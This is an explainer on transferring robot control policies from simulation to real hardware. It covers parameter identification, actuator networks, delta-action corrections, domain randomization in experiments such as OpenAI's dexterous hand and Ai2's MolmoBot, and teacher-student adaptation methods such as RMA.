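If a 10 N push accelerates an object at 3 m/s² and a 20 N push accelerates it at 8 m/s², the extra 10 N produced an extra 5 m/s², so the mass is 2 kg. Without friction, the 10 N push would have produced 5 m/s², so friction accounts for the missing 2 m/s², which makes μ about 0.20. Engineers call a parameter *identifiable* if the recorded data can determine its value. Here, identifying the mass and the friction takes two pushes of different force.

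The two pushes also have to differ enough in force. If the second push were 11 N instead of 20 N, the true acceleration would be 3.5 m/s². With a sensor that can be off by up to 0.1 m/s², the measured difference between the two accelerations could range from 0.3 to 0.7 m/s², and the estimated mass from 1.4 to 3.3 kg. With pushes of 10 and 20 N and the same sensor, the estimate would be between 1.92 and 2.08 kg.

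Shin and colleagues work out how an error in one number leaks into another for a mass that moves against a drag. In their model, each step moves the mass by b times the push u, minus c times its speed v. If the estimate of c is wrong, the best-fitting estimate of b is on average wrong by

$$\hat{b}-b=(\hat{c}-c)\,\frac{\sum_t u_t v_t}{\sum_t u_t^2}$$

If the machine pushes steadily while the mass is moving, u and v are large at the same moments and much of the error carries over. If it pushes hard only while the mass is almost still and then lets it coast, the products of u and v are close to zero and almost none of the error carries over. The team simulated both kinds of motion, and the fitted models reproduced the recorded motion about equally well, with an error close to the sensor noise. But only the push-and-coast motion gave the right values of b and c, and only the model fitted to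 it predicted a new motion accurately. Engineers therefore need to test a fit on motion that they did not use for fitting.

For a whole robot, Shin and colleagues use a computer to search for commands that make the parameters' effects easier to tell apart. For each parameter, they calculate how much of its effect on the motion could not be reproduced by changing the others. They split a 10-second run into five parts and score each parameter on the part where this amount is largest, so one stretch of walking can reveal the knee friction and another the body's mass. *Active Embodiment Identification with Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots* (2026) takes a related approach, training robots to seek out informative movements and estimate their own physical parameters from them.

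Shin and colleagues first tested their method on a simulated four-legged robot that stood in for the real one. Policies trained with the simulator's default parameters fell in 22 percent of tests on the stand-in. Fitting the parameters to data from ordinary walking cut this to 2.6 percent, and fitting them to data from the specially designed motions cut it to 0.7 percent. Ordinary walking data was therefore enough for most of the improvement. The stand-in was easy to match because it ran in the same simulator with different parameters, so some setting would reproduce it exactly.

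Shin and colleagues fitted 60 motor and joint parameters for a real humanoid, the Booster K1. The squared prediction error on new motions fell by 14.4 percent, compared with 11.9 percent for ordinary walking. The average error in joint angle fell from 1.15 to 1.07 degrees, and they say the robot's control improved only a little. Some of the remaining error may be sensor noise. The rest probably comes from properties those parameters leave out, such as body mass, which the team did not try to fit without external cameras to track the robot.

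### When no setting fits

Fitting the numbers in a simulator's equations can help only so much if the equations themselves are wrong. Motors were an early example. In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) took apart a Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, and weighed and measured its parts. They put the results into a simulator that used the textbook motor equation, which makes turning force proportional to current. The simulated robot walked, but the real one often sank to the floor or could not lift its feet. Real motors produce less and less extra force as the current rises, so the team replaced the proportional relationship with a curve that flattens out. They also sent a brief pulse to a motor, timed how long the sensors took to report the movement, and added that delay to the simulator.

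Tan and colleagues tested how much the improved simulator mattered by training 100 controllers in each of three ways, then running the best three from each group on the Minitaur robot, three times each. The first group trained in the original simulator, and the second in the same simulator with random shoves. Both did well in simulation and poorly on the robot. The third group trained with shoves in the improved simulator and did about as well on the robot as in simulation. Training with shoves had not made up for the original simulator's bad model of the motors. With the improved simulator, the robot also learned to gallop, at 1.34 m/s in simulation and 1.18 m/s in reality.

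The Minitaur's motors drive its legs directly, which makes them fairly easy to describe with equations. ANYmal, a heavier four-legged robot, has springs between its motors and legs. An existing model of its joints had nearly a hundred parameters, and Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, tuned a model of this kind for more than a week without much success. Neither policies trained with it nor policies trained with ideal motors could take a single step on the real robot without falling.

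They replaced the equations with a small neural network, an *actuator network*. It calculates a joint's turning force, in newton-metres, from the joint's speed and its distance from the commanded angle, both now and 10 and 20 milliseconds ago. To collect training data, the team had the robot move its feet in waves of different sizes and speeds, touching and leaving the ground, while people pushed it. This data collection took less than four minutes because 12 identical joints recorded data 400 times a second. On recordings not used in training, the network's average error was 0.74 newton-metres, compared with 3.55 for a model that assumes an ideal motor.

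The network supplied the forces at the joints, and the rest of the simulator kept its ordinary physics. The trained policy ran at 1.58 m/s in simulation and 1.5 m/s on the real robot, where the previous record was 1.2 m/s. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024), a review, names motors as a dominant source of modelling error for such robots. It also describes a simulator with better equations for yielding ground, from soft beach sand to asphalt. Policies trained in it did better on such terrain than policies trained on rigid ground.

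### Correcting the output or the input

Engineers can also keep the simulator as it is and train a second model to correct it. The correction can go on the simulator's prediction or on the command that goes into it:

$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)+r(s_t,a_t) \qquad\text{or}\qquad s_{t+1}=f\big(s_t,\;a_t+\Delta(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

A simulator can be corrected with a *residual model* of the dynamics or a *delta-action model*. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend these corrections when the simulator's basic assumptions are wrong, and cite examples for soft robots and for the air forces on fast drones. Champion-level racing drones also used residual models.

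Suppose the simulator gives the 2 kg block half its real friction. It predicts accelerations of 4 m/s² for a 10 N push and 9 m/s² for a 20 N push, when the real values are 3 and 8. A residual model can match the data by subtracting 1 m/s² from each prediction, and a delta-action model can match it by subtracting 2 N from each push. If the robot then pushes the block against a wall with 10 N, the residual model makes the block accelerate away from the wall at 1 m/s², unless the training data included walls. The delta-action model reduces the push to 8 N, and the block stays still because the simulator still enforces its own physics. However, a delta-action model can only produce motions that some command would produce in the simulator, so it cannot make a rigid carton dent.

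In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) taught a Unitree G1 humanoid athletic movements copied from videos of people. They trained policies in simulation, ran them on the robot, and recorded the result with motion-capture cameras. A second network then learned, also by reinforcement learning, to add corrections called delta actions to the recorded commands, so that the simulated robot ended up where the real one had. The training penalized large corrections. If the simulated motors were too strong, for example, the network would learn to weaken the leg commands until the simulated robot failed to jump, like the real one. The team then trained the policies further in the corrected simulator and ran them on the robot without the corrections, which in this example would weaken motors that were already weak.

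Before the real tests, the methods were compared in a second simulator that stood in for reality. In the table, the replay column shows how far the simulated body drifted from a recorded motion after one second of the same commands. The tracking columns show how well the retrained policies followed the hardest movements. An attempt counted as a failure if the body strayed by more than half a metre on average.

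| Correction | Replay error after 1 s | Tracking error, hard movements | Success, hard movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 mm | 148 mm | 100% |
| Fitted parameters | 78 mm | 165 mm | 100% |
| Residual model | 68 mm | 137 mm | 67% |
| Delta-action model | 38 mm | 129 mm | 100% |

After a quarter of a second, the simulator was off by about 20 mm with or without the delta-action correction, but the error then grew more slowly with the correction. Fitting parameters barely improved the replay and made the tracking worse, although Gao and colleagues tried only a coarse set of values for the robot's mass, balance and joint controllers. A finer search might have done better.

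On the real robot, the correction reduced the average position error from 61 to 50 mm for a kick and from 159 to 112 mm for a basketball celebration that was not in the training data. These gains are useful, but they come from two movements, and on hardware the team compared the method only with no correction. The data was also hard to collect. Correcting all 23 joints would have taken more than 400 recordings, but the movements overheated the motors and two robots broke during collection, so the team recorded 100 clips and corrected only the four ankle joints.

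### Fitting again after each round of practice

Training a policy in the fitted simulator changes how it moves, which may expose simulator errors that the earlier recordings didn't reveal. To address this, *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (Chebotar, Handa and colleagues, 2018) introduced SimOpt, which alternates between training and fitting. It fits a range of plausible settings instead of a single one. In each round, a policy trains on settings drawn from the current range and then runs three times on the real robot. SimOpt runs the same policy in 9,600 simulated variations and moves the range towards the settings that best match the real runs. It limits how far the range can move in one round, because a policy may behave erratically in a simulator very unlike the ones it trained in.

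In one task, a robot arm had to swing a peg hanging from a soft rope into a tilted hole. The standard procedure puts the simulator into each recorded state, but the team could not track the bends in the rope. Instead, they ran each simulated attempt from the start and compared the paths of the arm and the peg with the real ones. The first policy missed the hole, the second got much closer, and the third succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts. In another task, the first policy for opening a drawer pushed the handle so hard with one finger that the gripper came open. After one round of fitting, the policy opened the drawer in all 20 attempts. As with the block, errors in the fitted values could cancel each other, since more damping could offset an overestimate of how much the arm's joints give way.

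SimOpt needed only six real runs for the peg and three for the drawer, but those runs were attempts at the task itself, and the first ones failed.

### Rebuilding a scene from a video

The simulator also needs a model of the kitchen where the robot will work, which fitting the robot's joints does not provide. Engineers used to build such scenes by hand, but they can now reconstruct a particular scene from images, a process they call *real-to-sim*.

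*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) builds a simulated scene from one ordinary video. It estimates the distance to each point, cuts out the objects one by one, generates a three-dimensional shape for each, and works out where it stands. It splits cabinets and drawers into moving parts. A physics program then pushes apart any objects that overlap. Across 12 scenes, the reconstructions scored 0.81 to 0.92 for accuracy, where 1 is perfect. Three minutes of manual adjustment per object raised the scores to between 0.93 and 0.99.

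SimFoundry can also vary the scene, for example by changing a mug's shape, moving the objects or proposing new tasks. Ranawaka and colleagues report that training on altered objects, layouts and tasks improved average real-world success by 17, 21 and 40 percent respectively, without any real-world training of the policies. Success reached 29 percent on real tasks held out of training.

The masses and friction coefficients in these scenes are guesses that SimFoundry gets from a vision-language model, an AI model that answers questions about images. The identifiability problem applies here too, since a full carton and an empty one can look exactly the same on video. The guesses can still be good enough for tasks where a wide range of forces works, but the gripper's wrong value of 0.5 would have been a reasonable guess too. Reconstructing moving parts from images is also unreliable, and Aljalbout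 and colleagues see a considerable gap between the inferred and real mechanisms.

*Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) is an announcement from World Labs, a company that develops models for generating three-dimensional worlds. The company's system builds a simulation from recordings of the robot, the objects and demonstrations of the task. World Labs then checks each simulation by running the same commands on the real and simulated robots. It says that policies trained with "zero real-world training data" routed cables and moved test tubes for an hour without help. These are a company's claims about its own product, and a single hour is a small sample for estimating how often a robot fails. The policies may have had no real training data, but the simulations they trained in were built from recordings of the real task and checked against the real robot.

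### What earlier physical tests can and cannot reveal

The results with Minitaur and ANYmal also depended on earlier physical tests. Tan and colleagues' controllers worked without fine-tuning on the physical robot, but the team had already corrected the motor model after seeing the real Minitaur sink to the floor. Hwangbo and colleagues report that their policy for getting up after a fall worked on its first attempt on the hardware. The actuator network used to train it had learned from minutes of real movement, and the team later relaxed a limit on joint speed to raise the success rate to 100 percent.

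These two successes are still encouraging for rehearsal, because the measurements made beforehand were much safer than the final action. Weighing a leg, timing a motor's response and waving the feet about are fairly harmless, and nobody had to throw ANYmal on its back thousands of times to learn how its motors behave. The actuator network also remained useful outside the movements it had learned from. When the trained policies ran on the real robot, the network's average error rose from 0.74 to 0.97 newton-metres, while the ideal motor model's rose from 3.55 to 5.74.

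The policies kept working without retraining for three months, even though ANYmal gained about 2 kg in some configurations and received a new joint drive with a spring three times as stiff. Hwangbo and colleagues had trained them on 30 versions of the robot with different masses and dimensions, which probably helped.

Gentle tests work when the intended action involves the same physics as the test, but they can miss effects that begin only at higher speeds or forces. Shin and colleagues keep their robots safe by leaving the walking policy unchanged and varying only its commands, but this limits the robots to motions the policy can already make. The heat that stopped Gao and colleagues from recording more jumps and kicks would not have shown up in a slow walk.

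The gripper's 5 N test has the same weakness. It measures friction well, but the carton's walls might hold at 5 N and buckle at 12.5 N, and repeating the test at 5 N would not reveal this. The engineer could find out by crushing a few spare cartons from the same batch, because cartons are cheap and nearly identical, but this method doesn't work for an object that has no spare.

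## Domain randomization: training one policy for many possible worlds

An engineer who cannot measure the friction of every carton can instead train the gripper on many friction values. In *domain randomization*, the training program draws new simulator settings at the start of each episode, such as friction coefficient, carton weight and motor strength, and a single policy has to do well across all of them. The engineer then needs to know only that the real values fall within the ranges being sampled.

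### The average case and the worst case

*How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (2019) gives the objective as a formula. With ξ for one setting of the simulator, θ for the adjustable numbers in the policy and J for the policy's expected score, it is

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big]$$

Here p is the distribution that the settings come from, and the engineer chooses it. Worst-case training, which engineers also call robust training, judges a policy by the setting in which it does worst:

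$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\xi}\;J(\theta,\xi)$$

Suppose the engineer knows only that μ lies between 0.35 and 0.7. Holding the 10 N carton takes a squeeze of at least 5/μ, so a fixed grip of 14.3 N is just enough for the most slippery carton and holds all the others. Under the earlier reward of 1 point for a held carton minus 0.02 per newton, this grip scores 0.71 every time. If all values of μ are equally likely, it is the best fixed grip by either objective, but it squeezes the least slippery cartons twice as hard as necessary.

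Training for the average score and training for the worst case produce different grips when slippery cartons are rare. If 99 cartons in 100 have a μ of 0.7 and one has 0.35, a grip of 7.1 N gets the best average score, 0.85, but drops the slippery carton. Worst-case training still produces a grip of 14.3 N. A policy with an excellent average score can therefore fail every time in a setting that was rarely sampled in training.

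Suppose the engineer extends the range of μ down to 0.3 to be safe. The most slippery carton then needs 16.7 N, but the cardboard crushes at 15 N, so no fixed grip works for every carton. If a crushed carton counts as a failed lift and all values of μ are equally likely, average-case training settles just below 15 N and fails to lift the 8 percent of cartons that are too slippery. Under worst-case training, the hand learns never to close its fingers, because every squeeze fails on some carton and loses points, while not squeezing scores zero.

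A narrow range is also risky. If the lowest μ in the range is 0.35 and the real cartons have a μ of 0.3, the 14.3 N grip can carry only 8.6 N, and the hand drops them all. The range has to include the real value, or come close to it, and still be narrow enough for one policy to handle. A policy that estimates the friction during the lift can avoid some of this trade-off.

### From noisy simulators to random worlds

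The idea of domain randomization predates the term. Working with the Khepera robot, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey found that simulation matched reality best when they gave the simulator as much noise as they had measured. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, then proposed a different use for randomness. The engineer first decides which few features of the world the behaviour needs, models those, and varies them a little from trial to trial so that small errors in the model don't matter. Everything else in the simulator is there only to make the program run, and the engineer varies it so much that a controller relying on it will not score reliably.

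A simulator built this way can be crude, and Jakobi called such simulators minimal. In one test he evolved controllers for a gantry robot at the University of Sussex that had to tell a triangle from a square by sight and steer towards the triangle. He reports that the controllers that scored reliably in simulation were extremely robust on the real robot, even under very noisy conditions. He later evolved a controller for a walking robot with sixteen motors, which wandered about and avoided obstacles. An ordinary simulator would have struggled to predict the result of so many motors moving at once.

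Twenty years later, researchers applied the same idea to neural networks that use camera images. Sadeghi and Levine (2016) trained a network to fly a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, and it avoided collisions in real indoor flight. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) note in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* that its training images were all synthetic, with widely varied rendering settings. Tobin and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects on a table using simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. It located real objects to within about 1.5 cm, accurately enough for a robot arm to grasp them. The simulated images did not have to look real, because a network that has learned to ignore thousands of odd textures can ignore real ones too.

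Peng and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to push an object to a target while randomizing the simulator's physics, including the masses and damping of the arm's links. The policy then worked on the real arm.

### A robot hand that turns a block

In the best-known test of the method, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI put a block on the palm of a Shadow Dexterous Hand, a robot hand with five fingers and 24 joints moved by tendons (*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, 2018). The policy had to turn the block to one given orientation after another without dropping it. Motion-capture cameras tracked markers on the fingertips, and either these cameras or three ordinary ones tracked the block.

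The team measured the real hand and adjusted the simulator to it, but the simulator remained crude. It treated all bodies as rigid and turned the joints directly, without tendons. So the training program multiplied many of its physical quantities by a random factor at the start of each episode:

| Quantity | Range of the factor |
|---|---|
| Size of the object | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Masses of the object and the parts of the hand | 0.5 to 1.5 |
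| Surface friction | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Damping in the joints | 0.3 to 3 |
| Strength with which a motor pulls towards its target | 0.75 to 1.5 |

It also varied the strength and direction of gravity and the joint limits, and added noise to the observations. To stand in for effects the simulator lacked, it delayed and disturbed the commands, occasionally froze a marker's position, and nudged the block with small random forces. For the cameras, it varied the lighting, the viewpoint, and the colours and textures of everything in the scene.

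Randomization made learning much slower. The policy needed about 3 years of simulated experience to master the block in a single simulator and about 100 years to do as well with all the randomization. On OpenAI's computers, this increased training time from an hour and a half to 50 hours.

The team scored the policy by how many rotations it completed in a row before it dropped the object, spent more than 80 seconds on one rotation, or reached 50. The figures below come from 100 trials per task in simulation and 10 on the real hand.

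| Task | Median in simulation | Median on the real hand | Range on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 50 | 13 | 1 to 50 |
| Block, with one wrist joint locked | 50 | 28.5 | 9 to 50 |
| Block, tracked by ordinary cameras | 33 | 11.5 | 1 to 46 |
| Eight-sided prism | 30 | 5 | 1 to 27 |

The real hand did much worse than the simulated one on every task. Still, over the ten trials in the first row, it completed 188 rotations and failed nine times, or about once in 22 attempts.

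Andrychowicz and colleagues then retrained the policy with parts of the randomization switched off and ran each version on the real hand, alternating between versions in case the hand changed during the tests. Without any randomization, the median fell from 13 rotations to 0. It was 2 without the random physics, and also 2 without the delays, nudges and other stand-ins for effects missing from the simulation. Without noise in the observations, it was 8.5. The fully randomized policy completed at least one rotation in all ten trials, while the policy trained without randomization failed to complete any in six of ten.

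Stand-ins such as random nudges replaced effects that nobody had modelled. A random nudge differs from the stretch of a tendon, but a policy that keeps hold of the block despite random nudges apparently copes with some of the disturbances a tendon causes. Training with random shoves wasn't enough for the Minitaur robot, which did poorly on hardware until Tan and colleagues corrected the motor model.

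The hand also failed in conditions that the randomization didn't cover. It most often dropped the block while tilting its wrist down, and the edge of an object sometimes caught in a screw hole that the simulated hand didn't have. With a ball, the hand never managed more than a few rotations in a row. The team thinks this may be because it had not randomized rolling behavior, or because a rolling object is more sensitive to imperfections such as the screw holes. The hand itself kept breaking, and each repair changed it slightly.

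### The Rubik's cube and ranges that widen themselves

The block policy needed a good deal of human tuning. The team chose the randomization ranges by hand, tried the policy on the robot, changed the ranges and tried again. So although the policy had no training on the real task, it succeeded only after earlier attempts on the robot.

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) automated the choice of ranges with a method called *automatic domain randomization*. Training starts with a single simulator set to values measured on the real hand, so every range has zero width. From time to time the program fixes one quantity at the edge of its current range, draws the others at random as usual, and records how many goals the policy reaches. If the average over such episodes is above an upper threshold, the program moves that edge outward, and if it is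 below a lower threshold, it moves the edge back in. This keeps the training worlds about as varied as the policy can handle.

For the gripper, the friction range would start at 0.5 and widen in both directions. It would stop widening downward on its own at about 0.33, because below that no fixed grip can hold the carton without crushing it. The method thus finds the widest range the policy can handle, but the only information it uses about the real μ is the initial measurement.

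The initial measurements still mattered. The real hand's outer finger joints move together in a way the earlier simulator got wrong, so Akkaya and colleagues added simulated tendons and pulleys and fitted them to recorded movements, which improved performance significantly. They built the simulated cube from 26 pieces that could jam against each other. With perfectly sharp edges, it was much harder to turn than a real cube, so they shaved 1.4 mm off each edge. They then trained the policy more or less continuously for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines, accumulating roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience.

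An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn, and the hand carried out the turns. OpenAI reported that the hand solved the cube in 60 percent of trials when the scramble took 15 turns to undo, and in 20 percent when it took 26, the hardest case. These rates come from ten trials, in which sensors inside a modified cube measured the angles of its faces. If the turns were independent, the rates would correspond to about 97 and 94 percent success per turn. The hand was fairly reliable at each step, but one drop ended the trial, and the hardest scramble required 26 turns without a drop.

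Akkaya and colleagues explain the transfer partly by memory. Both hands used a recurrent network, which carries information from one decision to the next. In the block experiments, the researchers could use the contents of this memory after five seconds to predict whether the block was larger or smaller than average, and they were right in 80 percent of cases. Block policies without memory reached a median of 3 or 3.5 rotations on the real hand, compared with 13 with memory. The team tested these policies at different times, so repairs to the hand may explain part of the difference.

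Later work moved from one familiar object to many. *Visual Dexterity* (2022) describes a single controller, trained in simulation to reorient hundreds of objects, that ran on a real hand without further training. When it was rewarded only for reaching the target orientation, the object tended to swing back and forth around the target, so the training also penalized movement of the object and fingers. *Sampling-based Exploration for Reinforcement Learning of Dexterous Manipulation* (2023) describes how other groups have turned a cube in the hand by touch alone. Its own policies turn large and irregular objects held between the fingertips, without support from the palm, using only sensors in the hand.

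### When randomization provably works

Chen and colleagues asked when a policy trained this way must do well in reality. They treat the randomized simulator as a set of possible worlds that includes the real one, though nobody knows which it is. They assume that training finds the policy with the best average score over the set. They bound the policy's *loss*, the difference between its score in the real world and the score of the best policy for that world. A policy can have a large loss but no performance gap, as when a gripper squeezes too hard in both simulation and reality.

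Suppose there are M worlds, and some cautious policy loses at most C points in each. Its losses over all the worlds add up to at most M × C. The trained policy has the highest average score, so its total loss is no larger. No loss is negative, so the trained policy's loss in any single world, including the real one, is also at most M × C. Proving that a good cautious policy exists is therefore enough to limit the trained policy's loss in the real world, even if nobody ever uses the cautious one.

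The cautious policy that Chen and colleagues construct spends some time finding out which world it is in and then acts accordingly. For a task of H steps, they obtain

$$\text{loss}=O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^{3}H\log(MH)}\right)$$

O(·) means the loss grows no faster than the expression in the brackets. D is the average number of steps the machine needs to get from any situation to any other by the quickest route. The loss grows roughly with the square root of the task's length, H, so the loss per step shrinks as the task gets longer. If the worlds differ clearly somewhere, the machine can identify the real one quickly, and the loss grows only with the logarithm of H.

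Memory lets a policy adapt to the conditions it meets. Suppose a gripper has to lift 1,000 cartons in a warehouse where the friction coefficient μ is the same for every carton, and is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.35. Without memory, the best fixed grip is 14.3 N. If μ is 0.7, that grip scores 0.14 points less per lift than a grip of 7.1 N, or 143 points less over all 1,000 cartons. A policy with memory can try 7.1 N on the first carton and, if it slips, use 14.3 N from then on. Compared with using the best grip for that warehouse from the start, it loses at most 0.86 points in total, however many cartons follow.

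The policy with memory did well because it could recover from dropping a carton. Chen and colleagues' guarantee likewise assumes that the machine can get from any situation to any other. They show that without this assumption, the loss can grow in proportion to H, the worst possible rate. For example, if the first carton holds a vase, the test that identifies the warehouse also breaks the vase. The guarantee is therefore weakest for a single short task with an irreversible step.

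Real simulators have infinitely many settings, since friction can take any value in a range. For this case, Chen and colleagues also assume that the policy scores about the same in worlds close to the real one, and their bound on the loss includes a division by the probability that a random draw lands close to it. That probability falls quickly as the ranges widen. If "close" covers a tenth of the range for each of five quantities, only one draw in 100,000 is close to reality in all five. The bound is an upper limit on the loss, and the OpenAI hand, with far more than five random quantities, did much better than this calculation would suggest. But the bound, like the gripper example, suggests that widening the ranges can hurt the policy even when the real world is safely inside them.

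### A bet on diversity

Most groups that train robots for many household tasks still use a large amount of real data. In 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, tried to do without it. Ranjay Krishna, who leads one of its teams, calls this "the opposite bet" in The AI Economy's *Ai2 Rethinks Robotics Training With a Simulation-First Approach to Physical AI*. His team expected that greatly increasing the variety of simulated scenes, objects and camera positions would narrow the gap.

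*MolmoB0T* (2026) describes a network called MolmoBot that learned by imitating simulated demonstrations, with no data from real robots. Scripted planning programs with full knowledge of each simulated scene produced 1.7 million demonstrations of picking things up, putting them down, and opening doors and drawers, using 94,000 simulated environments and more than 11,000 different objects. The team randomized friction, inertia, joint damping, lighting, textures and camera positions, and disturbed the planners' movements so that the data would cover a wider range of situations. A planner that missed or dropped an object tried again, so the data also included recoveries from mistakes.

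The Ai2 team compared MolmoBot with π0.5-DROID, which had trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data, some of it from the same type of robot arm. Each had to pick up a named object and put it in or on another, in 120 real trials. MolmoBot succeeded in 79 percent of them and π0.5-DROID in 39 percent. There were 30 trials in each of four rooms:

| Room | MolmoBot | π0.5-DROID |
|---|---|---|
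| Workroom | 90% | 27% |
| Bedroom | 87% | 10% |
| Kitchen | 70% | 63% |
| Office | 70% | 57% |

In the kitchen, the camera looked over the robot's shoulder, as it usually does in π0.5-DROID's training data. The two policies were only two successes apart there, so much of MolmoBot's lead seems to come from coping with unfamiliar camera positions. Randomizing the cameras was meant to teach this ability, which helps anyone setting up a robot in a new room.

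The team also trained a network with the same design as an older model, π0, using only the team's simulated data. This version succeeded in 47 percent of the 120 trials, compared with 9 percent for the π0 trained on real data. Because the two networks share a design, the difference must come from the training, which is strong evidence that simulated data can be more useful than the real data available so far.

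The result is weaker evidence that diversity alone closes the gap, because MolmoBot was built on a model that had already learned from a huge collection of images and text. The team froze that model's vision network during robot training to keep it from adapting to the simulator's quirks. So although all the robot data was simulated, the network's ability to recognize a mug did not come from simulation.

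The team then varied one kind of diversity at a time, using smaller training sets of up to 50,000 pick-up demonstrations, and tested each policy in 30 real trials. More demonstrations improved real performance. Raising the number of object types from 10 to 100 helped in simulation, but the real success rate soon levelled off. Adding environments made little difference in simulation or in real trials. Ai2's researchers suggest that a few object types already contain enough different shapes, and that the pretrained vision network may make extra environments unnecessary. Either explanation would mean that this task did not require much of the variety in the full data set.

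Apart from diversity, the form of the policy's joint commands mattered a great deal. MolmoBot performed about equally well in simulation with target positions or changes from the current position, but target positions worked much better on the real arm. For the humanoid robot in *FetchMan*, position changes worked better. Without hardware tests, a team would have had trouble choosing correctly for both robots.

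### Where contact gets difficult

Pulling a door open leaves less room for error than picking up an object and putting it in a bowl. Many grips will work on the object, but a robot opening a door has to keep hold of the handle while its arm and wheeled base follow the door's arc. A version of MolmoBot trained only on doors opened 78 percent of them in simulation. In nine trials with a real robot and three doors, it grasped the handle four times and opened the door twice.

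*MolmoB0T* attributes part of this to hardware faults, which affected five of the nine trials, but both successes were among those five. In the four trials without a fault, the robot bumped its base into something twice, reached its joint limits once, and failed to grasp the handle once. Two of the doors had handles on the right, which were rare in the training data. Nine trials are too few to give a reliable success rate, but these failures look like ordinary policy errors, and at least the handles point to a gap in a data set meant to be diverse.

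The Ai2 team limited its data to rigid objects and objects with hinges or slides, because it could simulate those accurately. It lists soft objects and tasks that depend on prolonged or precise contact as unsolved, and expects that reliable use may need data from the place where the robot will work. We therefore can't tell from the 79 percent figure how well the approach would work for folding a towel or pushing in a plug.

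Domain randomization will probably run into trouble because every randomized version of a simulator still uses the same equations. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simplified contact models can produce unstable grasps and internal forces that don't exist. The random nudges on OpenAI's hand show that crude substitutes can sometimes make up for missing physics, but the same hand failed with a ball.

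Policies for contact-heavy tasks can still transfer, as the peg-insertion policies in *IndustReal* did. But Tang and colleagues had to know which parts of the simulated contact were wrong before they could adjust the training to account for them.

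## Adapting during the attempt

Domain randomization trains one policy for many possible worlds, but sometimes no single action suits them all. Suppose the gripper handles full and empty cartons, and μ is 0.5 for both. A full carton weighs 10 N and needs a grip of at least 10 N. An empty one weighs 1 N and needs only 1 N, but with no contents to support its walls, it crushes at 8 N. Any fixed grip strong enough to lift the full carton would crush the empty one.

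The earlier policy, which tightens the grip by 1 N at each decision while it detects slip, can handle both the empty and the full carton. If it starts at 2 N, it lifts the empty carton without tightening. The full carton stays on the table at first, while the hand rises at 5 cm per second and the fingers slide up its sides. By the time the grip reaches 12 N, the carton is rising with the hand and the fingers have slid about 9 mm.

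In *adaptation within an attempt*, the machine changes what it does in response to what its sensors record during that attempt. The weights of the policy's network stay fixed, and only its inputs change. *Learning across attempts* uses the outcome of one try to improve the next, as SimOpt did when the arm missed the hole with its first policy and came closer with its second. A machine that gets only one try can use only the first of these.

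### A teacher that has the answers

An engineer can write the gripper's rule by hand because it adjusts only one number. A walking robot has a dozen or more motors, and few people could specify how each should respond to wet sand. Reinforcement learning could in principle train a network to choose these responses from the robot's recent sensor readings, but the network would have to learn to interpret the readings and to walk at the same time.

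*Teacher-student training* splits the job in two. The engineer begins by training a *teacher* policy in simulation and giving it *privileged information*, meaning facts that the simulator has but the real robot's sensors cannot supply, such as the exact friction and load. The teacher therefore only has to learn how to act. Next comes a *student* policy, which receives the readings the real robot will have, usually over a stretch of recent time. At every step, the program works out what the teacher would have done and adjusts the student to come closer to it:

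$$\min_{\pi_s}\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\pi_s(o)-\pi_t(s)\big\|^2$$

Here π_t(s) is the teacher's action given the full state s, and π_s(o) is the student's action given its observations o. The student has a correct action to copy at every step, which makes learning much easier than having to infer good actions from a score.

The student usually controls the simulated robot for at least part of this stage. Otherwise, it would see only the teacher's smooth walking and get no practice with the stumbles its own mistakes cause. Once the student copies the teacher well enough, the engineer discards the teacher and runs the student on the real robot.

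*Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* credits Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, with first showing that this works for four-legged robots. Their student walked over rough ground better than conventional controllers did. When they trained the same student network directly by reinforcement learning, with the same reward but no teacher, it failed to learn to balance and walk even in simulation. When they drew the teacher's training terrains evenly from the whole range of difficulty, many were too hard, and the simulated robot fell before it could learn much. Matching the difficulty to the teacher's current ability gave much higher success rates on the test terrains.

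### Half a second of walking

In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) changed the design so that the student estimates the conditions instead of copying the actions. They worked with the A1, a 12 kg four-legged robot, and used no camera. In the first stage of training, one network compresses 17 values from the simulation into 8 numbers. The 17 values are the load and its position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the height of the ground. A walking policy learns to use the 8 numbers by reinforcement learning.

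In the second stage, another network, the *adaptation module*, learns to estimate those 8 numbers from the last half second of the robot's movements and commands. This works because a joint never moves exactly as commanded, and the difference depends on the ground and the load. The first stage took about a day and the second about three hours on a desktop computer with one graphics processor. On the real robot, the policy runs 100 times a second and the module updates its estimate ten times a second. An earlier method needed 4 to 8 minutes of real walking in each new setting, and a robot that cannot yet walk there may break itself while collecting that data.

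The team compared the approaches in simulation, under conditions slightly more varied than in training. Friction, load and other properties changed at random about once a second.

| What the policy receives about the conditions | Success in simulation |
|---|---|
| The true 8 numbers | 76.2% |
| RMA's estimate of the 8 numbers | 73.5% |
| Nothing (domain randomization) | 62.4% |
| An estimate of the 17 physical facts | 56.5% |
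| RMA's policy with the module switched off | 52.1% |
| 8 numbers tuned on practice runs | 41.7% |

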